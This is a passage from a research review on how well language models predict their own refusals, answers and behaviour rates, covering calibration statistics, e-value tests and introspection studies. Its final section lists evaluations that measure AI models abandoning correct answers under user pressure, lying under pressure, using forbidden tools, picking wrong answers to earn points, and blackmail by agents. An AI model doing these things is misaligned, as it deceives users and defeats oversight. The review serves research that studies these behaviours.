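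d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A d′ of 0 means the predictions carry no information about which prompts the model will refuse. A negative c means the model leans towards predicting refusal.

Sonnet 4 made 60 false alarms and only 3 misses. Its d′ and c imply that it refused about 235 of the 900 prompts, which gives a hit rate of 98.5% and a false-alarm rate of 9.1%. The corresponding z values, 2.17 and −1.34, give a d′ of 3.51 and a c of −0.42. Sonnet 4 was right more than 99% of the time when it predicted that it would answer, but only about 79% of the time when it predicted a refusal, a difference that the overall accuracy hides.

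Llama had the strongest bias towards predicting refusal, and Gondil attributes its low accuracy to this bias, since its d′ is close to those of the Claude models. But Llama's published figures are inconsistent. Its d′ and c imply a false-alarm rate of 22%, while its 68.7% accuracy on requests it almost always answered implies a rate of about 31%. The true d′ is probably lower than the published 3.29. Llama's confidence was also misleading, since its accuracy was 76.3% at top confidence but works out at about 94% for its other predictions.

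The calibration errors depend on how the 1–5 confidence scale translates into probabilities, which Gondil does not state. The errors are consistent with 5 meaning 100% and 4 meaning 80%. If that is the mapping, most of each model's calibration error is the gap between 100% and its accuracy at confidence 5.

### Where the errors fall

Gondil also sorted the requests by how often each model refused them, and found that prediction was much harder when a model refused some wordings of a request and answered others. Accuracy on these mixed requests was 75% to 79% for the Claude models, 66% to 69% for GPT-5.2 and 56% to 67% for Llama. Each request had three wordings, so always predicting the more common outcome for a mixed request would be right two times in three. By that standard, the Claude models had some ability to predict their responses to individual wordings, and GPT-5.2 had almost none.

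Gondil expresses the same effect as a 40% to 75% fall in d′, but that comparison is unsound. If a model answers every wording of a request, there are no refusals to detect, and its hit rate is undefined. The standard correction for extreme rates then sets the hit rate to 50%, so d′ depends only on the false alarm rate. GPT-5.2's d′ of 1.78 on "safe" requests is about what this correction produces from an error rate of 3.6%. The accuracies are better evidence of the boundary effect.

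Almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Gondil takes this as a sign that models are rarely undecided, but with three wordings the rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured indecision more directly by sending each of 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label (refuse, partial or comply). With random sampling off, 5% to 12% still did, partly because the grading model made errors. For about 8% of prompts, the most common label covered only 40% to 60% of the replies. Most of these prompts asked for copyrighted text.

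Errors peaked at harm level 4 ("likely harmful") instead of level 3 ("borderline"). Sonnet 4 was wrong on 20.7% of level 4 prompts and 9.0% of level 3 prompts. The "borderline" label described level 3 poorly, because the refusal rate there was 0.3%, compared with 57% at level 4. Most errors were false alarms, in which the model recognised a request as harmful, predicted that it would refuse and then answered.

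A simple benchmark is a rule that predicts refusal for every prompt at harm levels 4 and 5 and an answer for every other prompt. If these refusal rates are Sonnet 4's, as its total of about 235 refusals suggests, the rule would have made about 65 errors, compared with 63 when Sonnet 4 predicted its own behaviour. High accuracy on these requests therefore doesn't require self-knowledge beyond what a person could guess from the harm level.

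The effect of topic was less consistent. All four models did poorly on weapons, with accuracies of 86% to 92%. On hate speech, the Claude models were almost perfect, but GPT-5.2 had its worst result, at 82%. Most models had only 90 prompts per topic, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

### What counts as a refusal

The question "Will you refuse to answer this request?" leaves it unclear whether a partial refusal, such as "I can't do that, but I can help with this", counts. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy fell by 15 to 32 points for the Claude models and GPT-5.2, but by only 0.3 points for Llama, which rarely gave partial refusals. This reversed the order of Llama and GPT-5.2, with Llama at 79.7% and GPT-5.2 at 56.8%.

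GPT-5.2's drop of 32 points means that at least 289 of its 900 replies were partial refusals, which is at least 80% of its roughly 360 full and partial refusals. Its score depends much more on how the grader treats these replies than on whether the model can foresee them. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that nine of 18 newer frontier models hedged but still helped with requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses, which yes/no measures of refusal miss. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by defining refusal in the question, or by asking for separate probabilities of a full refusal, a partial refusal and an answer.

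### Evidence from later studies

Newer models have replaced all four that Gondil tested, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment on their successors. The closest later study, *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026), also used older models: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini. Mittal asked each model to state its refusal policy for 45 categories of harm, then checked 47,496 responses. The share of responses that matched the stated policy, averaged over categories, ranged from 25% for Llama to 80% for o4-mini. In most mismatches, the model had said it would refuse every request of a certain kind and then answered one.

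These scores are much lower than Gondil's, but here the models stated general rules without seeing the requests, and most of the harmful prompts were altered versions of 450 originals. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals but only 23% of the altered prompts, and the other models' refusal rates also fell. A model's stated policy may describe how it treats plain requests but not disguised ones.

There is little evidence on how well recent models predict their own refusals. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Strangers to Themselves*. They included a generic-agent control, which Gondil's study lacks, but none of their nine evaluations measures refusal.

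### The e-value for a yes/no forecast

Gondil analysed the predictions only after collecting them all. The sample sizes below are new calculations, based on the published accuracies, of how long a sequential test would take.

Let P be the forecast probability of an event and q the probability the tester bets on. The e-value is

E = q/P if the event occurs, and E = (1 − q)/(1 − P) if it does not.

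If the forecast is calibrated, the event occurs with probability P, so the mean of E is

P × q/P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)/(1 − P) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

The event being forecast is that the model's prediction is correct. The proof holds for any q the tester chooses before seeing the outcome, but it requires P to lie strictly between 0 and 1. A wrong forecast of 100% gives an infinite e-value, as Henzi and colleagues note, so a single error refutes it. All four models made errors at top confidence, so if 5 on the confidence scale meant 100%, the test would end at each model's first such error. The calculations here therefore use 95% for top confidence, which is an assumption.

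Suppose a tester bets that Llama's true accuracy at top confidence is 76.3%. Each correct prediction multiplies the capital by 0.763/0.95 = 0.80, and each error multiplies it by 0.237/0.05 = 4.74. After fifteen predictions, the capital is 7.7 with three errors and 45 with four. At the published accuracy, three or four errors are the most likely results.

### How many forecasts the test needs

Because the multipliers compound, the capital's long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of E. If the event's true frequency is a, this growth rate is

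g = a ln(q/P) + (1 − a) ln((1 − q)/(1 − P)).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives a/q = (1 − a)/(1 − q), so the best bet is q = a. The capital reaches 20 after roughly ln 20 / g forecasts, or about 3/g. For GPT-5.2, g is 0.898 × ln(0.898/0.95) + 0.102 × ln(0.102/0.05) = 0.022, which gives 135 forecasts. When the gap between a and P is small, g is roughly proportional to its square, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed to detect it.

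The tester does not know a in advance but can base each bet on the model's record so far, adding half a success and half a failure so that the bet is never 0 or 1. The early bets are poor. The tester starts at 50% and loses nearly half the capital if the first prediction is correct. After ten correct predictions in a row, only 0.29 of the starting capital is left. Over n forecasts, estimating a this way reduces the logarithm of the capital by about half the logarithm of n, compared with knowing a from the start. The table shows this effect, and its last column gives the approximate number of top-confidence forecasts in the study if the tester uses only one wording of each request.

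| Model | Accuracy at top confidence | Forecasts needed if the tester knows it | Forecasts needed if the tester learns it | Forecasts available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.3% | 15 | 21 | 237 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.8% | 135 | 250 | 261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.3% | 197 | 370 | 256 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.4% | 1,300 | 3,000 | 196 |

These are averages, and individual runs would vary widely. Llama would fail the test quickly. GPT-5.2 might or might not fail before the requests ran out. A tester would probably not detect that Sonnet 4.5 is too cautious if top confidence means 95%, and would have almost no chance of finding anything wrong with Sonnet 4.

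Sonnet 4's result shows a weakness of betting on whether predictions are correct. The model was right much less often when it predicted a refusal than when it predicted an answer, and the errors partly cancel when the tester combines the two kinds of prediction. The tester can avoid this by betting on the probability of refusal. A top-confidence "yes" then becomes a forecast of 95% and a top-confidence "no" becomes a forecast of 5%, and the tester can bet on each separately.

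### Learning a separate bet for each forecast

A model that states probabilities freely may use dozens of values, too many for the tester to learn a separate bet for each. Henzi and colleagues solve this with isotonic regression, which assumes only that the true frequency does not fall as the forecast rises. Among such curves, it finds the one that makes the observed outcomes most probable. Where the observed frequency falls as the forecast rises, it merges neighbouring forecasts and uses their combined frequency.

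This invented example starts from a pilot run with 20 requests at each of five forecasts. The bet uses each merged group's refusal count plus 0.5 and its size plus 1.

| Forecast of refusal | Refusals out of 20 | Isotonic fit | Bet | Multiplier if the model refuses | Multiplier if it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 7% | 1.43 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 6 | 25% | 26% | 1.28 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 4 | 25% | 26% | 0.51 | 1.49 |
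| 80% | 12 | 60% | 60% | 0.74 | 2.02 |
| 95% | 15 | 75% | 74% | 0.78 | 5.24 |

The model refused more often at a forecast of 20% than at 50%, so the fit merges the two groups into one with 10 refusals out of 40. Suppose the next six forecasts are 95%, 50%, 95%, 20%, 80% and 95%, and the model refuses only the first request. The capital starts at 1 and moves to 0.78, 1.2, 6.1, 5.6, 11.4 and 59.7, so the tester can reject calibration after the sixth request. For a forecast between two of these forecast values, such as 65%, the tester interpolates between their bets.

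A model's refusals could become rarer as its forecasts rise, contrary to the assumption. Henzi and colleagues prove that the ideal form of their test still detects this and every other kind of miscalibration if the sample is large enough. When refusals become rarer as forecasts rise, the best curve that never falls is a flat line at the overall refusal rate. That line differs from the forecasts, so betting on it against them still makes money.

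The ideal test averages the results over every possible ordering of the data, which is impractical for more than a handful of cases. In practice, the tester fits the curve to a random half of the data, bets on the other half, and averages the e-values from many such splits. An average of e-values is also an e-value, so the result is valid, but only if the tester fixed the sample size in advance. To be able to stop at any time, the tester can instead fit the curve to a pilot run, or refit it after each outcome using only earlier data.

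Learning a whole curve takes more data than learning one number. In simulations with 1,024 to 8,192 cases, the practical test raised false alarms at most 1% of the time, below the permitted 5%, but it found slight errors reliably only with more than about 2,000 cases. A version given the true probabilities did about as well as the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, so the practical version's lower power comes from splitting the data and estimating the bets. Ebrahim (2026), a master's thesis comparing about 30 tests of this kind, found similarly low power. In 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 cases with a slight error, most of the e-values were between 0 and 1. A study with 300 requests is therefore too small for this method to detect errors unless the forecasts are badly wrong.

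The advantage over the Hosmer-Lemeshow test is that the tester does not choose any bins. On the Taiwanese credit card data, Henzi and colleagues tried 80 reasonable binnings of one set of predictions, and the Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected calibration at the 5% level for about half of them. Their own test gave an e-value of 20.04, and different random splits gave values between about 16 and 27. The evidence was still borderline, but a researcher could not have got a clear pass or a clear failure by choosing a different split.

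### The PIT for yes/no outcomes

A tester can also apply the randomised PIT to refusals by coding an answer as 0 and a refusal as 1. If the forecast chance of refusal is 95%, an answer gives a random number between 0 and 0.05, and a refusal gives one between 0.05 and 1. If the forecast is 5%, the two ranges meet at 0.95 instead.

With numerical outcomes, PIT values can be uniform even if every forecast is wrong, as in the example of the unfocused forecaster. But Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that with yes/no outcomes the PIT is uniform exactly when E(Y | P) = P. If the true frequency after a forecast P is a, the PIT density is (1 − a)/(1 − P) below the point 1 − P and a/P above it. The step at that point has height (a − P)/(P(1 − P)), which is zero only if a = P. Different forecasts have their steps at different points, so the steps cannot cancel,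 and the overall density is flat only if a = P for every forecast.

The result already fails for three outcomes. In their counterexample, adapted here to refusals, a model alternates at random between two forecasts. The first gives 50% to an answer, 50% to a partial refusal and 0% to a full refusal, while the true frequencies are 75%, 25% and 0%. The second gives 50%, 25% and 25%, in the same order, while the true frequencies are 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. Both forecasts are wrong, but their errors cancel and the PIT is uniform. A PIT histogram is therefore not enough to test separate probabilities of partial and full refusals.

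Even for yes/no outcomes, the added randomness makes the test slower. A PIT of 0.97 could come from a refusal after a 95% forecast, which is expected, or after a 5% forecast, which is a surprise, and a tester who sees only the PIT cannot tell which. Suppose half of each model's top-confidence predictions predict a refusal, and these are as accurate as the other half. With the best possible bet on the PIT alone, the capital would reach 20 after about 24 forecasts for Llama, 250 for GPT-5.2 and 500 for Sonnet 4.5, instead of 15, 135 and 197.

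If the tester also looks at each forecast, this loss disappears. The best bet then has the same two levels as the PIT density, (1 − a)/(1 − P) and a/P. These are the yes/no e-values for q = a, so the random number no longer affects the result. The direct bet gives the same result and is simpler, so there is little reason to use the PIT for yes/no forecasts.

### Three wordings of one request

The calculations so far assume independent requests, but Gondil's data contain three wordings of each request. The Claude models behaved the same way on all three wordings for 87% to 89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for 75%. Three wordings therefore provide much less information than three unrelated requests. The published 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, 94.4% to 96.9%, is about as wide as it would be for 900 independent prompts. If the three wordings always had the same result,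 the margin of error would be about ±2.3 points instead of ±1.3.

The damage is greater in a sequential test. Suppose a model's top-confidence predictions are right for 95% of requests, but when it is wrong about one wording, it is wrong about all three. Its forecasts are calibrated over the pool of requests, but like the model that faced ten rewordings of a borderline request, it cannot learn from its earlier errors.

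A tester who places the wordings one after another and bets on 76.3% multiplies the capital by 4.74 three times, or by 106 in total, for each request the model gets wrong. One such request among the first three is enough to push the capital past 20. This happens 14% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is at least 14% instead of the intended 5%.

The simplest repair is to draw one wording of each request at random and discard the others, which loses two-thirds of the data. The 5% limit then holds again if the requests are independent draws from a pool. Alternatively, the tester can set the bets for all three wordings before seeing any replies, then multiply the capital by the average of the three e-values. Each e-value has a mean of 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, so their average does too, however closely the replies resemble one another. The capital also grows at least as fast on average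 as with one random wording, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

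## Properties of answers: does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A rule based only on harm level predicted refusals about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 did, so an accurate self-forecast is not by itself evidence of privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say.

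Testing a model for privileged access requires a second forecaster to compare it with. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested whether a model predicts its own answers better than another model trained on the first model's answers. Much of the later work responds to this experiment.

### Training a model on its own answers

The forecasts in this experiment concerned a property of an answer, not the whole answer, because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical framing and respond to the prompt as usual. For example, if the model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", and the hypothetical question asks for the second character of its answer, the correct forecast is "u". Other questions asked whether a number would be odd or even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The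 model had to reply without any written reasoning, and its real answer came from a fresh context with random sampling turned off.

At first, the models did about as well as a forecaster who always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained them further (fine-tuned them) on 30,000 hypothetical questions from six datasets, each paired with the correct forecast. On six other datasets, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

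A second model was trained on the same number and mix of examples about the first model. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's answers with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so the gap can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with an advantage of only 0.8 points on its own answers. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama's answers levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

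The training examples contained only each model's single most likely answer, but the forecasts also reflected how often the model gave other answers. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time, so an ideal forecaster asked repeatedly for that character would also answer "a" 70% of the time. On a dataset of animal sequences, Llama's average deviation from this ideal was 23.0 points before training and 8.7 after. Training on another model's answers reduced it only to 21.3. Llama's improvement was smaller for other properties.

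### Forecasts after the answers change

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's forecasts of its own behaviour change when that behaviour changes. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would keep predicting its old behaviour. They took the GPT-4o that could predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. The training also changed its answers to other prompts. On prompts where the answer had changed, its forecasts matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. On questions about ethical stance, which had only two possible answers, 76% of the forecasts matched the new answer, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

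Memorised facts cannot explain this result, but Binder and colleagues call it indirect evidence, and it is weaker than the comparison between models. Training on Claude's choices might shift a model's real answers and its forecasts (its replies to hypothetical questions) in the same direction, even if the forecasts don't depend on the real answers.

The ability was also narrow. The models struggled to predict the third word of an answer or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They could not tell whether their answers would lean towards an opinion in the prompt. The training did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, including one in which copies of a model had to coordinate with each other. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, working out its answer internally and then reading off the property.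 That would explain these failures, because a model can work out one word this way far more easily than a whole story.

### Privileged access or similarity?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out a gap in this argument. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, so it may be hard to train either one to predict the other. Any model resembles itself more than it resembles another model, so it would predict itself better even if similarity were all that mattered. A fairer test would compare a model's predictions about itself with a near copy's predictions about it.

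Their own experiments used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of one model that differed only in their random starting point. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature, where one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. For each pair, they first measured the model's preference directly as

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each sentence. They then asked the model which sentence was better English and calculated a second preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its two possible replies. If a model can report on its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than a near copy's.

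Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the better one's ΔMeta predicted the other's ΔDirect, but using the same model for both gave no improvement beyond the effect of similarity. They also found no evidence of privileged access in an experiment on choosing the next word in a text. Within a single model, the two methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

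These results don't refute the earlier ones. Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues also found that models predicted themselves poorly without it. A model asked which sentence is better English can also answer from its knowledge of grammar, without predicting which sentence it would be more likely to write. But the objection about similarity still holds, because comparing Llama with GPT-4o cannot show whether Llama has information about itself or whether any sufficiently similar model would have predicted Llama as well.

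A tester who only wants good forecasts can ask the model itself, whatever the source of its advantage over other predictors. The source matters to a tester who wants to know whether the model has private information about its own behaviour. If a near copy predicts that behaviour equally well, the information is not private to the model.

Later comparisons also disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Training helped both, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that an outside analyst did better than the models themselves when both had the same record of past behaviour. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations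 by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which produce none, also had the advantage.

Similarity could explain that last result too, because every outside explainer came from a different model family. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports another finding that similarity could explain. Researchers who train a language model to interpret another model's activations usually get better results if they start from a copy of the model being interpreted. The copy already represents information in the same way, so it has less to learn.

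### Models without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same advantage in models that had no training in self-prediction. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- Predict a particular word of an answer, such as the third.
- Predict which side of an ethical dilemma the model will favour after reasoning about it.
- Identify which of several similar prompts produced a given answer.
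- Write clues to a secret word, from which a new instance of the model must guess it.

Only the first two are self-forecasts in the sense used here. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Across the tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). Accuracy at predicting a particular word ranged from 38% to 60%, while every model scored above 90% on the clue task, so that task does little to distinguish them. Naphade and colleagues did not control for similarity between models, so their result supports an advantage in self-prediction but doesn't show what causes it.

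The dilemma task comes closest to the forecasts a tester would want, because the model must predict a conclusion it has not yet reached. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. Each model reasoned through each dilemma ten times, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave for the two actions. They also asked each model to predict, without reasoning first, the probabilities it would give after reasoning, and separately to give its immediate "gut" answer. For GPT-5.2, the forecast was much closer to the reasoned conclusion than the gut answer was.

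The measure of closeness was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. It penalizes overconfidence because it grows quickly when a forecast gives a low probability to something that happens often. If a model gives action A a probability of 60% after reasoning but 95% without reasoning, the divergence is 0.56. A constant forecast of 50% would have a divergence of only 0.02. GPT-5.2 might therefore have done better at forecasting because the question made it more cautious. A fairer test would add a constant 50% forecast and another model's forecast of GPT-5.2.

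### Predictive accuracy and mechanism

Researchers disagree about how well models predict themselves and how they do it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) deals mainly with the second question. It re-examines studies in which a model is given texts labelled according to its own internal activations and then has to label new ones. Simple classifiers given only the input, before the model had processed it, did as well as the models or better, so success at this task need not mean that a model knows its own activations. When Singh and colleagues removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the texts, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

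The harm-level rule for refusals shows the same weakness in self-forecasts. Binder and colleagues' design largely avoids it, because the second model sees the same question. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, but argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent facts about its own internal states, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". A model that works out "Fuji" and reads off the "u" represents only the answer.

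Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguishes self-modelling, which is knowing how you would respond in some situation, from introspection, and reserves the word "introspection" for a model's access to its current internal states. On Lindsey's reading of the experiments by Binder and Song and their colleagues, models model themselves better than they model others because each has access to its own learned concepts. But the experiments don't show that a model is aware of how it is processing information.

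Lindsey tested for introspection by inserting the activation pattern of a concept into a model and asking the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues ran a version of this test on open models and added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. The models often reported this as an inserted thought too, so they may only have been detecting that something was odd.

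A tester can score a model's forecasts of its own behaviour without knowing how the model produces them. The mechanism matters more outside the test, because a forecast that depends on the same internal causes as the behaviour is more likely to stay accurate when the behaviour changes.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes a way to look for such shared causes. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose products for fictitious characters with hidden preferences, then asked it to state those preferences as numbers. Early in training, its choices already fitted the preferences well (correlation 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reports. The researchers then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but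 differed in the accuracy of their reports. In the models with more accurate reports, the parts that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting (average similarity 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the other models). Testers might one day use such measurements to judge forecasts of behaviour too rare to observe, but so far the evidence comes from one artificial task.

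Naphade and colleagues also propose a mechanism. In another Qwen3 model, they found that the forecasting question made the model spread its attention over more of the text than the direct question did. Imposing the wider pattern on the direct question reproduced 23.9% of the change in the model's answer. But the forecasting question was also longer, which alone would tend to spread attention. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by training models to report internal facts that a researcher can look up, such as which component of the network processed a given word. These reports are not forecasts of behaviour, so accurate ones would not show that a model can predict its own answers.

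### Betting on the better forecaster

The published comparisons analyse the results after collecting them all. A tester can also compare two forecasters while the outcomes arrive. After each outcome, the tester calculates the squared error of both forecasts and takes the difference

d = (outside forecaster's error) − (self-forecast's error).

The value d lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the self-forecast was better. The tester chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 before seeing the outcome, then multiplies the capital by 1 + λd. Under the null hypothesis that the self-forecasts are no better, the expected value of d is at most 0, so the expected multiplier is at most 1. The multiplier is therefore an e-value, and the usual threshold of 20 applies.

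In this invented example, the question is whether a model will choose the more wealth-seeking option, and λ is 0.8.

| Self-forecast | Outside forecast | Wealth-seeking? | d | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | Yes | 0.32 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 30% | 60% | No | 0.27 | 1.22 | 1.53 |
| 70% | 50% | No | −0.24 | 0.81 | 1.23 |
| 90% | 50% | Yes | 0.24 | 1.19 | 1.47 |
| 20% | 30% | No | 0.05 | 1.04 | 1.53 |
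| 60% | 20% | Yes | 0.48 | 1.38 | 2.12 |

At this rate the capital would reach 20 after about 24 questions.

Binder and colleagues scored single answers instead of probabilities, so the error is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. The value of d is 1 if only the self-forecast is right, −1 if only the outside forecast is right, and 0 otherwise. The speed of the test depends on how often both forecasters are right on the same question. If Llama's and GPT-4o's successes at predicting Llama were independent, only Llama would be right on 33% of questions and only GPT-4o on 16%. The best stake would be 0.34, and the capital would reach 20 after about 104 questions. With other patterns of overlap, it would take between 26 and about 170 questions. Detecting GPT-3.5's advantage of 0.8 points would take more than 40,000 questions, again assuming independence.

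### Better at some point or better on average

The null hypothesis that self-forecasts are "no better" has two versions. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, use the null that one forecaster is no better than the other at any step. They also rescale each score difference by an amount that depends on the two forecasts. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, object that few people would believe this null about two unrelated forecasters. Rejecting it shows only that one forecaster was better at some step, which may be no surprise. They instead test the null that one forecaster is no better than the other on average.

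Suppose a model predicts itself worse than an outsider does on 100 number puzzles, then better by the same margin on 100 ethical questions. A tester who stakes almost nothing on the puzzles and a lot on the ethical questions can build up a lot of capital. That is good evidence against the every-step version, even though the self-forecasts have no advantage on average.

If the tester keeps λ fixed throughout, the simple product is also valid for the average version. Let m be the expected value of d at some step, given everything that came before. The expected multiplier is 1 + λm, which is never more than e^(λm). Dividing each multiplier by its e^(λm) gives a new product that is not expected to grow at any step, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the running average of m never rises above 0, the divisors multiply to 1 or less, so the capital never exceeds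 the new product and also has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

The same argument gives an estimate of the advantage. With at least 95% probability, the average advantage after t questions is more than

(ln K − ln 20) / (λt)

at every t, where K is the capital at that point. If the independent version of the Llama comparison ran for 300 questions at its average rate of growth, this lower limit would be about 5.5 percentage points, compared with an observed advantage of 16.7. Choe and Ramdas provide intervals that adapt to how much the differences vary and give an upper limit too. They applied them to forecasts of 25,165 baseball games by a betting-odds site and the news site FiveThirtyEight. The betting odds were better on average, but the interval clearly favoured them only from about the 10,000th game.

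The every-step version is reasonable for a scientist asking whether any privileged access exists, since an advantage on a single type of question would be a discovery. A developer deciding whether to ask the model or an outside predictor needs the average version.

### What calibration leaves open

A calibration test compares one forecaster's predictions with the outcomes, so it can't show whether another forecaster would have done as well. A model can pass by always predicting the overall rate of the behaviour, and so could anyone else who knew that rate.

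A forecaster can also fail the calibration test and still have useful information, as Forecaster B did in the earlier example with four kinds of request. Even comparing squared errors would not reveal this, because Forecaster A, who had no discrimination, had the same average squared error of 0.25, so d would average zero.

The tester can correct this by recalibrating both forecasters on a pilot run, for instance with the isotonic regression used for refusals. The pilot would show that refusal is almost certain when B forecasts 30% and compliance is almost certain when it forecasts 10%. After this correction, B's error would be close to 0 and A's would still be 0.25. The test remains valid because the tester fixes the corrections before the new outcomes arrive. The test that Binder and colleagues call calibration is already closer to this comparison, since they matched each forecast to the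 model's behaviour on the same prompt and gave the second model the same test.

Beating one outsider is not enough to show privileged access, because a different outsider might have matched the model. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A stronger test would use several outsiders, including a near copy of the model with the same training examples. The tester would keep a separate capital for each outsider and reject the null hypothesis only when the smallest capital reaches 20. If any outsider is at least as good as the model, the capital from that comparison has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, so the smallest capital does too. This rule needs no correction for the number of outsiders, but it is only as fast as the slowest comparison, which would probably be the one with the near copy.

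## Rates of behaviour: twelve models on nine evaluations

Developers often want to know how frequently a model will do something across many situations, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can forecast such rates. They compared each model's forecasts about itself with forecasts that need no self-knowledge, including a generic-agent control, which is a forecast of the same behaviour for capable AI agents in general.

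### Measuring the rates

In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test with 57 subjects, and the user then insists that a different option is right. Each subject is a condition, and the model's rate for that condition is the share of its initially correct answers that it abandons, based on 20 questions per subject. The task is to forecast this rate for each subject, such as law or astronomy.

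Six of the other eight evaluations cover MMLU accuracy, demographic bias, lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, and blackmail or similar acts by an AI agent. The remaining two use a simulated airline help desk to test whether the model breaks company policy or hands the customer to a human. The twelve models include nine distinct ones, because Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each tested with and without reasoning.

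The main score is the Pearson correlation between forecast and measured rates across conditions. It is 1 if the two form a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Blandfort and Pawar also give 0 to a forecaster who states the same rate for every condition.

Even a perfect forecaster would not score 1, because a rate measured on 20 questions is noisy. If a model's true rates average 30% and vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, sampling noise adds a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the true rates would correlate only about 0.84 with the measured ones. This maximum correlation is called the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it by simulation for each model and evaluation, and dropped combinations with a ceiling below about 0.71.

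To avoid choosing methods that did best by chance, the researchers tuned the wording of the questions on 34 subjects, froze it, and scored the forecasts for the other 23 subjects only once. They wrote down their main claims before scoring this test set.

### Fifteen ways to predict a rate

The simplest of the fifteen methods is to describe the situation and ask the model how many times it would take the action in 100 situations like it. Other methods give the forecaster the model's measured rates in other conditions, or the exact questions from the evaluation. When given the exact questions, the model predicts the outcome of each one separately, and the average of these predictions is its forecast for the condition.

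The table gives the average correlations for the main comparisons.

| Information | Model's forecast about itself | Forecast about AI agents in general | Forecast from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (average of their self-forecasts) |
| The model's rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (an outside analyst) |
| Exact questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (average of their self-forecasts) |
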